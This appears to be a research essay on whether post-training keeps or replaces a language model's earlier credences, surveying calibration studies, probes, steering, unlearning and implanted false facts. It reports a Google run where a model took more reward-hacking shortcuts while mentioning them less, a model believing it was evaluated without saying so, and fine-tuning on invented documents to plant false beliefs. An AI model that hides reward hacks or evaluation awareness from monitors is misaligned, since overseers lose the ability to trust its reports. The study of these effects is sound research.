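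Cheng also quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what can happen when training acts directly on a model's reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run, which did not contribute to any production model, for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

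If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to about 80, a drop of only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop in wording must then have had some other cause, such as the model writing less about each shortcut it mentioned.

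This result concerns a model's reports of its conduct, not its credences, but penalising expressions of doubt could have a similar effect. A model might stop writing that the evidence about the bridge is mixed but still give that evidence the same weight. Or its estimate might change because of what it now writes, as happened with the people who wrote essays against their own views. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because they left signs in the model's solutions. An unmentioned credence may leave no sign in a one-word answer, so a researcher would have to look for it in the model's bets, plans or activations.

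## What post-training leaves in place inside a model

Some developers publish a model's parameters from both before and after post-training, so researchers can put the same questions to both versions and compare their answers and activations. These comparisons leave little doubt that post-training often makes models more confident than their accuracy justifies. It is much harder to tell whether a model's earlier degree of belief has survived.

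### Calibration before and after

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public parameters. An early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that instruction tuning made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse and that RLHF then left it roughly unchanged.

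These studies usually report the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with an average confidence of $c_m$, and a share $a_m$ of them are right, the error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|a_m - c_m\right|$$

A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.89 and was right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.19.

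In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured this error for six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they had used for the pretrained model and once with its own *chat template*, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's.

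| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, instruction tuning added 0.13 to the calibration error and the chat template added another 0.03, even though accuracy rose. The effect was small for the larger Llama model and very large for the smaller Gemma model. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, post-trained models were again less well calibrated, but the pretrained models were already poor, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52. A model can therefore have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages before post-training begins.

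Two other findings are reasons not to treat poor calibration as a sign of what post-training did to a model's beliefs. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. By this measure, pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly but not when they reasoned step by step first, even though their parameters were the same. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened many measures of calibration but may have improved some on open-ended questions.

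It is also hard to say which stage of training is responsible. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that comparing a pretrained model with its released successor combines the effects of RLHF, instruction tuning, safety training and formatting. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tests three training methods separately on the same model with the same data. But it starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has already had instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show what happened to the pretrained model's confidence.

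For a dispositionalist, these studies show that post-training changes two of the dispositions that make up a credence, direct answers and reports of confidence, but they don't test bets, plans or responses to evidence. A representationalist learns less from them, because a model's answer could change whether post-training replaced its credence or only masked it. Calibration error is also an average over many questions, so it could rise even if the model's probability for one proposition stayed the same.

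### Answers in chats and in documents

Post-training has a larger effect on near-certain errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pretrained models and their post-trained versions 22,267 short factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each pretrained model gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and its post-trained version gave 10 to 35 times as many.

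The average is a geometric mean, which favours long answers. Suppose the first token of a name has a probability of 0.80 and the four tokens that complete the name are certain. The mean is then $0.80^{1/5}$, or about 0.96, so the answer counts as near-certain even though the model gave a 20% chance to a different first token. If post-trained models write longer answers, this could explain part of the increase.

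Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat template was responsible. For three models, they counted near-certain errors with and without it.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this well. Without the template, 51% of the increase remains for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and only 15% for Llama 3 8B. The rest appears only with the template, although post-training presumably taught the models to respond to it this way.

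Removing the chat template eliminates 83% of Llama 3 8B's near-certain errors without changing its parameters. A dispositionalist could say that much of the model's old caution survives outside chats, although chats are too much of an assistant's work to be a marginal exception. A representationalist would ask whether the plain prompt retrieves the model's earlier credences or just elicits a more tentative style of writing, and the error counts are compatible with both explanations.

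The template also marks some words as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that it was correct. The researchers went through all four answer options in turn, so the models had not chosen the answers themselves. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points when they measured it by the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

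An extra 16 points for each of four options adds 63 points to their total, although only one option can be right. Moving an answer from one speaker's turn to another's provides no evidence for the answer either. A functionalist who defines belief partly by its typical causes therefore has some reason to think that the extra confidence isn't part of any credence. For a dispositionalist, a model whose confidence in p depends on who appears to have asserted p doesn't match the pattern of dispositions for a credence of 0.70 or 0.89.

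A similar problem arises with wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its chat version and found that rewording a question changed the chat version's answers more than the pretrained model's. The pretrained model was already well calibrated on individual wordings. In this case, post-training seems to have made the pattern of answers less stable, which counts against the view that a pretrained model has only a jumble of tendencies until post-training turns them into a stable credence.

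### Confident errors inside the network

The old credence could remain intact in the earlier layers if post-training only added an override near the end of the network. Some evidence seems to point to changes there. Tomihari tracked how quickly different parts of a model approached their final values during reward training, and found that the output layer, which turns the last activations into logits, did so fastest. The other layers also changed, but more slowly. If only the output layer had changed, the same input would produce the same activations as before, and any credence they carried would still be there. The model's dispositions could still change, because everything it writes, including its plans and bets, passes through the output layer.

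Huang and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, as if the network had stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the two highest logits stayed below about 0.3 up to layer 26. It then rose above 4 within three layers, making the top token about 55 times as likely as the next. The network appears to be uncertain until its last few layers add false confidence.

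However, the same jump occurred when the post-trained model was right, and also in the pretrained model's few near-certain errors. Huang and colleagues had selected answers that ended with a probability of at least 0.95, so the gap had to widen at some layer. These networks seem to settle on a token through a late jump, with or without post-training. The early layers may also encode candidate answers in a form that the output layer can't decode, which would look like uncertainty.

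The network also did not seem to retain the right answer internally when it gave a wrong one. In near-certain errors, the correct token reached first place in about 4% of cases, both before and after post-training. In more than 35% of cases, it ranked below fiftieth. Probes trained on the middle layers found no sign of the correct answer either.

This is evidence against one kind of masking, in which a model still has the right answer but gives another. But the pretrained model usually didn't have the right answer. It spread its probability over several candidates. Post-training might have masked that uncertainty, and a probe for the correct answer wouldn't detect it.

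Other results from Huang and colleagues bear more directly on whether a model is only concealing its uncertainty. If it is, inviting it to express that uncertainty should help. When they instructed Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, its near-certain errors fell from 324 to 306 on a set of 4,422 questions, but it also lost about a third of its correct answers by hedging. In a separate test, they sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got wrong with near-certainty. In 68% of cases, the model kept giving the same false answer.

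Before post-training, disagreement between sampled answers was a useful warning of error. If a researcher picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random and guesses that the one with less disagreement is right, the guess is correct 78% of the time for the pretrained models but 51% of the time for the post-trained ones, barely better than chance. A dispositionalist can reasonably conclude that on these questions the old doubt has largely gone from the models' answers, including those they give when invited to be unsure. For a representationalist, the network might still encode the doubt, but removing the pressure to conceal it would no longer be enough to reveal it.

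The mathematics of direct preference optimisation helps to explain how training could remove doubt without supplying evidence. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of a preferred answer over a rejected one, compared with the reference model. If $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for this pair of answers and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

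The slope is negative for every finite value of $m$, so increasing $m$ always lowers the loss a little further. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the slope flattens from −0.05 when $m$ is 0 to about −0.002 when $m$ is 40. The ideal solution in the additive case had a finite shift because it assumed a finite difference in reward, but there is no such limit when raters always rank a pair the same way.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same preferences for ten passes. The average gap between its two highest logits grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after the eighth pass, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9% by the end. When they capped $m$, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and near-certain errors stayed close to their starting level.

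The later passes added no information to the first, so the model did not grow more confident in response to new evidence. A functionalist who defines credence partly by its typical causes might therefore doubt that the rise in confidence was a rise in credence, while a dispositionalist would ask only whether the model also came to bet and plan more confidently.

### Stored facts and the direction of truth

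Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after post-training. They used *causal tracing*, which locates information by copying activations from one run of a model into another run. The model first labels a true statement, that Paris is in France, "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then does the same for a false one, that Seattle is in France. The researchers then rerun the false statement, replacing one activation with the one from the same layer and position in the true statement. If the log-odds of "TRUE" over "FALSE" rise sharply, the answer depends on information at that point.

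Repeating this for every layer and position, and averaging over many pairs of statements, gives a map of where the network holds the information it uses. Du and colleagues made such maps for seven sets of statements. For Llama, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.979 to 0.998, and Mistral gave similar results. One set contained facts from the fine-tuning data, so the stability extends to subjects that post-training covered.

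But these maps can't show whether the model's confidence changed. Before comparing them, the researchers rescaled each map by its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero. If post-training had multiplied all the log-odds by 2.5, which would raise a probability of 0.70 to 0.89, the rescaled maps would have been identical, with a correlation of 1. The maps also average over statements, so they can't show what happened to any single statement.

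Du and colleagues then moved activations between the two models. Activations from the pretrained model almost always changed the post-trained model's answer as its own activations would. Transfers in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable while developing new ones. However, the post-trained model may never produce a pretrained activation itself, even if it can use one that a researcher supplies.

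This is still useful evidence for a representationalist. An old state would have its old effects in the new network, so if the post-trained model did produce that state, there would be good reason to count it as the same credence. The evidence matters less to a dispositionalist, because we don't normally ask what a believer would do if another network's activations were inserted into it.

Du and colleagues also compared how the models distinguish truth from falsehood. They subtracted a layer's average activation over false statements from its average over true ones to get a vector $t$, called the *truth direction*. If $h$ is the activation for a new statement, a probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as $\sigma(h \cdot t)$. The truth directions of the pretrained and post-trained models were very similar. On six test sets, a probe trained on the pretrained Llama and applied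 to the post-trained model came within about four percentage points of the accuracy of the post-trained model's own probe. Adding the pretrained direction to the post-trained model's activations, or subtracting it from them, also changed that model's answers about as effectively as using its own direction.

The method can detect change, since a similarly constructed direction for refusing requests was very different after post-training. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse all of a set of harmless requests, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

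So the truth direction probably survives post-training, but that doesn't show that any particular credence does. In the bridge example, $t$ could stay the same while $h \cdot t$ rose from 0.85 to 2.09, which would raise the probe's estimate from 0.70 to 0.89. The accuracy figures wouldn't reflect this rise, because both estimates count as "true". The tests also used simple factual statements that are clearly true or false, rather than ones on which the training text was mixed.

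A representationalist needs a shared scale to compare a model's credences before and after training, but also needs a reading for p from each model. A dispositionalist can take the steering results as evidence that similar mechanisms produce the models' answers, but the results don't show what those answers are.

Du and colleagues examined whether *entropy neurons* explain the change in confidence. Much like temperature, these neurons make a network's output more or less certain without changing which token ranks first, so a change in them might have explained a general increase in confidence. Du and colleagues used output weights to identify ten such neurons in the last layer of each model. The sets largely overlapped, and the shared neurons had similar properties, so they conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference. But similar output weights show only that each neuron has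 the same effect when it is active, and post-training could still have changed how active the neurons are.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

Other research appears to offer stronger evidence of a hidden credence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations carry better information about its accuracy than its own reports. They had models answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

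In a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate on prompts that didn't mention confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The two probes' directions in the activations were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). If the directions are exactly at right angles, a researcher can raise stated confidence by moving the activations along the second probe's direction without changing the first probe's estimate of accuracy.

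The relationship also depended on the task. Miao and Ungar found a confidence direction by comparing average activations for high and low confidence, and an accuracy direction by doing the same for high and low accuracy. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. At −0.63, the direction of greater stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy.

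They then controlled stated confidence by steering. For each question, they added one of ten notes to the prompt, or none, to elicit different levels of confidence. The steering vector was the average activation for high-confidence replies minus the average for low-confidence replies. Vectors from pretrained models also worked in the post-trained versions. In the table, strength is a multiple of the average activation size, and the other figures are average stated confidence.

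| Post-trained model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Miao and Ungar say that the direction partially survives post-training. They suggest that post-trained models may be overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have. If so, the 0.70 might seem to have been kept but masked.

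The transfer experiment doesn't support that verdict. The vector that transfers is for stated confidence, not accuracy, so the experiment shows that the vector can still control what the model says about its confidence. The researchers built it from prompts meant to make the model express more or less confidence, so it may amount to an instruction about how to talk. Getting Llama to state an average confidence of 11.4% doesn't restore its earlier credences any more than telling a witness to sound doubtful restores an earlier memory. A restored credence would also have to return to the right value for each proposition, which an average can't show.

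Post-training can't have created the gap between the accuracy signal and stated confidence either, since Miao and Ungar found it in a pretrained model. The large errors in pretrained models' percentages on MMLU fit this finding. Post-training might still widen the gap.

It is also doubtful that the accuracy signal is a credence in p. The probe predicts how often the model will answer a question correctly. It could draw on signs of difficulty, such as an obscure subject or a long calculation, that have little to do with the evidence for any particular answer. A student may know that she usually gets questions about medieval bridges wrong without having any opinion about the answer to a particular one. An estimate that the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly also doesn't specify which answer it favours.

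Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to decide how strongly to steer each answer, so that stated confidence would match the predicted success rate. This cut the calibration error of stated confidence on mathematical problems from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral. The accuracy signal therefore contains useful information, but the researchers read it and adjusted the output themselves. They always steered along the direction for stated confidence, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the model itself uses the accuracy signal.

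For a representationalist, then, the model might use the accuracy signal without reporting it, or might not use it at all, and the signal can be a belief only in the first case. A dispositionalist would ask whether the model's unsteered decisions follow the signal, for example whether the model checks its work more often on questions where the probe predicts failure. If they do, the model's reports understate its doubts. If they don't, the signal is useful to researchers but has no bearing on the model's credence.

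### Decoding a state and showing that a model uses it

Probes can find accurate information that a network doesn't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from processes with hidden states, much like those Shai and colleagues used to train small networks. A probe could read an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states from the activations of OLMo-2-1B. But replacing the activations, even the whole vector at the chosen point, had no effect on the model's predictions. In another case, a probe also read the probabilities well in the first layers, but replacement failed there. A post-trained model could therefore realistically contain a 0.70 that it doesn't use.

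Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief-like representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained probes on the activations of whole layers and of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which supports use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some functionalist accounts.

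The abstract mentions no comparison of models before and after post-training. The results make it more plausible that models have credences whose survival we can ask about, but a model could meet all four conditions both before and after post-training and still have different credences. The moderate coherence can also make small changes hard to interpret. If a probe gives noticeably different values for sentences that mean the same thing, a researcher can't be confident that a change from 0.70 to 0.89 reflects the training rather than the choice of sentence.

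Even steering is limited evidence of use. Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change what a model writes, and a vector that makes it say "TRUE" may make that word more likely without changing the model's judgement. Better evidence would be a more specific effect, such as a change in whether the model pays to check the archive while its unrelated answers stay the same. The steering experiments by Du and colleagues measured only "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers, and those by Miao and Ungar measured mainly the stated number.

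*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods which match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile to show by themselves that a model has such states. Dispositionalists will welcome this conclusion, and representationalists who require a belief to play a functional role can accept much of it.

Newer tools produce descriptions in ordinary language instead of a single number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which, as they put it, the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings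 with independent methods. Such a belief comes close to "kept but masked", although it concerns the model's present situation rather than a credence from before post-training. The training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation and doesn't directly reward faithful ones, so a description could score well but be wrong about what the model believes.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their outputs may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A monitor can be useful if it flags suspicious cases for someone to check. But to show that a model retains a credence of 0.70 when it answers 0.89, a tool would have to read the degree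 correctly, for the right proposition, from a state that the model still uses.

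## Tests that separate a hidden credence from a new one

Besides looking for an old credence in a model's activations, researchers can try to bring it back by raising the temperature, rewording the question or training the model a little more. Suppose that after one of these interventions the post-trained model again gives a probability of 0.70 that the bridge had five arches. The old credence may have survived post-training, or the intervention may have created a new one with the same value.

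### Having a belief and being ready to form one

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished *dispositional beliefs* from *dispositions to believe*. Someone who isn't thinking about their computer still has the dispositional belief that it has a qwerty keyboard. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief that one doesn't yet have. Schwitzgebel gives an example in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4, but most people don't believe this about 112 until they do the sum.

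*Rational Belief*, a review of Audi's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes a dispositional belief from a disposition to believe partly by how a person gets to the proposition. People retrieve a dispositional belief from memory, whereas someone with only a disposition to believe has to form the belief first. Audi also separates a disposition to believe from the mere capacity to acquire a belief. In someone with the disposition, a cause of the belief is already in place, and they need only think of the proposition to believe it. The reviewer finds this valuable but thinks it needs more work, and Schwitzgebel allows that the border between believing and being disposed to believe is fuzzy.

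Frise discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a train passenger who has just woken from a nap and hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger will form many beliefs about the landscape as soon as he opens them, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet because they depend on new information. Training a model on the sentence "historians are 70% sure that the bridge had five arches" would be like opening the passenger's eyes. The model could give a credence of 0.70 afterwards, whatever its parameters had contained before.

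Other interventions are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains the model on questions about castles, and it then gives 0.70 for the bridge. If nothing in the new training bears on the bridge, the network probably already contained something that leads to this figure. It could be the old credence, which the model now retrieves. Or it could be several conflicting accounts of the bridge, which the model now weighs afresh, in which case the model had only a disposition to form a credence of 0.70.

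On Audi's account, it also matters that the model needed training at all. A person with a disposition to believe p need only think of p to form the belief, and for a model the closest equivalent is being asked about p. A model that gives 0.70 only after someone changes its parameters doesn't meet even this condition. A representationalist could reply that the training just removed an obstacle, as sobering up lets a drunk man remember his neighbour's name, but this reply works only if the training didn't supply the 0.70.

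Even a question can supply the credence that a researcher hopes to find. Frise describes psychological evidence that people partly rebuild a memory each time they retrieve it, and that a leading question can add its own content to what they recall. Similarly, asking a model "Aren't you really only about 70% sure?" could produce the 70% figure.

### Rescaling every credence at once

Changing a model's temperature adds no information about any particular proposition, so it can't teach the model the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their larger pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but the RLHF versions seemed very badly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. They called this a quick experiment and warned that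 more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

A temperature of 2.5 divides the difference between any two logits by 2.5. It would exactly undo post-training that had multiplied all the log-odds by 2.5. Such post-training would raise the probability of the bridge proposition from 0.70 to 0.89. The table applies the same division to three propositions after three possible effects of post-training.

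| Effect of post-training | 0.55 becomes | 0.70 becomes | 0.90 becomes | After dividing the log-odds by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies log-odds by 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.996 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Adds 1.24 to log-odds | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Moves every credence to 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

A general preference for "Yes" could add the same amount to all the log-odds. The bridge alone can't distinguish this from post-training that multiplies the log-odds, because its probability rises to 0.89 and returns to 0.70 in both cases. The other two propositions can, because they return to the wrong values if the preference added to their log-odds. A proposition with a low credence would make the difference even clearer, since multiplying its log-odds by 2.5 lowers 0.40 to 0.27, while adding 1.24 raises it to 0.70.

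When all three propositions end up at 0.97, no rescaling can separate them again. Any rule that uses only the model's present answers must give the same result for equal answers, so it can't return 0.55 for one proposition and 0.90 for another. The old differences might still exist in the activations, but they no longer appear in the output. Changing the temperature also never changes the order of propositions by probability, so if post-training moved the bridge proposition from above another one to below it, no temperature would move it back.

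However, probabilities that have been pushed close to 1 can look as if they have been lost. Huang and colleagues found that disagreement among a model's sampled answers was a useful warning of error before post-training but almost useless afterwards. If post-training raised the probability of the model's answer to 0.97 on one question and 0.996 on another, a few samples for either question would usually all agree, even though the probabilities still differ. Sampling at a higher temperature would help show how much information about likely errors remains.

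Kadavath and colleagues' result does not establish that the model's old credences came back. The temperature of 2.5 brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but they did not report whether it also returned each probability to its value in the pretrained model. A model can be well calibrated without recovering those values. Suppose post-training moved the bridge proposition from 0.70 to 0.90 and another true proposition from 0.90 to 0.70. Each confidence group would contain as many propositions as before, and as many true ones, so the calibration error would be the same even though both credences had changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that a model can get its calibration error close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. A model that was right 70% of the time and always reported 0.70 would look perfectly calibrated but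 would have kept none of the differences between its old credences.

A better test would compare the two models one proposition at a time. A researcher could choose the scaling factor that best recovers the pretrained model's log-odds on half of the propositions, then apply it to the other half. Smaller errors would mean that more had survived. If the recovered log-odds were typically wrong by 0.5, the estimate of the old credence about the bridge could easily be 0.59 or 0.79.

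Even a perfect match would not settle whether post-training masked the original credence or replaced it. If a man becomes more confident about everything by the same factor, anyone who knows the factor can work out his earlier confidence, but his degree of belief has still changed.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

More evidence comes from research on *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model lose knowledge that could be dangerous. A model may stop giving the right answers because the knowledge has left its parameters or because the knowledge has become harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model has lost this information if its parameters after unlearning would be no different, apart from random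 variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original parameters and $U$ the unlearning process, the information is gone when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing another. To apply this definition to the bridge, we would ask whether the post-trained parameters would differ in any predictable way if the pretrained model's credence had been 0.60 instead of 0.70.

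Rerunning pretraining with a different history is difficult, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They chose facts that are very hard to guess from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model, usually Llama 3 8B, on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model's accuracy on the held-out facts rose back towards its old level, the information must still have been in the parameters.

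Their *recovery rate* is the model's accuracy on held-out facts after unlearning and retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. All three unlearning methods they tested had recovery rates of at least 88% on facts the model had learned in pretraining, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a case where the correct result was known. They invented people with random birth years and gave the usual retraining to a model that had never seen this data. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years reached 31.2% at most, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Retraining therefore does little to raise accuracy on held-out facts that the model never learned.

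Another experiment applied the test to knowledge that was known to be hidden. The researchers taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find knowledge hidden by later layers, which is how many people imagine a masked credence.

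A failure to recover something is harder to interpret. When a model had learned the birth years through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tested only one set of facts learned this way. They also point out that each fact could be hidden in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

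Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, provide further evidence against re-teaching as the explanation for recovered performance. In their tests of two unlearning methods, training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely. Rewording the questions, or putting five examples before them, could increase accuracy more than tenfold. Changing the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so recovery through prompting is more like a person retrieving a dispositional belief than recovery through retraining is.

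These studies counted right answers, but a test of credences needs an extra precaution. Suppose a researcher retrains the model on the old figures for a hundred other propositions, and its credence in the bridge proposition then falls from 0.89 to the old figure of 0.70. Although the bridge proposition was left out of the retraining, the model may only have learned to be less confident in general. Dividing all its log-odds by 2.5 would also produce 0.70, even if the network had kept no separate trace of the old credence.

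The most informative propositions are therefore those in which the model now has the same credence but used to have different ones. If its credences in three propositions had risen to 0.97 and retraining returned them to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, a general loss of confidence could not explain the result. The model might still have produced these figures by generalizing from its training on similar subjects. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison model that had the same training except for the documents about the bridge. If it also gave 0.70 after the same retraining, that figure would not be evidence of a retained credence.

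A successful recovery is also weak evidence of what the model was doing beforehand. The network might have stored the value without using it, in which case the model would begin to bet and plan on it only after retraining connected it to the model's decisions.

### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also start with a belief that they know to be new. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time, and tested whether the model treated them like ordinary knowledge. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, instead of the actual 350°F.

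They compared three ways of implanting a fact: a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible, a method that directly edits the parameters associated with a particular fact, and *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the false fact as true. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents and the same number of ordinary web pages.

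Slocum and colleagues measured three things:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive scrutiny? They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that relied on the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
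- **Internal likeness.** Do the activations for the false fact resemble those for true statements? They trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to the implanted facts.

To measure generality and robustness, the researchers had another language model judge whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and they left out ambiguous replies.

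Synthetic documents often produced beliefs that passed all three kinds of test, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Direct editing did poorly on all three. System prompts did well on generality, but the model often gave up the false fact under pressure. Likewise, when the researchers told a model to *pretend* that a fact was true, it answered direct questions accordingly but did badly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning.

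Prompting and pretence are useful comparisons because they don't change the parameters, so whatever the parameters stored before is still there. The robustness tests could distinguish these cases from training on documents. The standard probe was much less useful, because it usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false after either prompting or training on documents. So a probe result of 0.89 for the bridge isn't enough by itself to show that post-training has replaced the old credence.

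In a stricter probing test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. When the false facts came from synthetic documents, the probe detected most of them, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have detected this difference.

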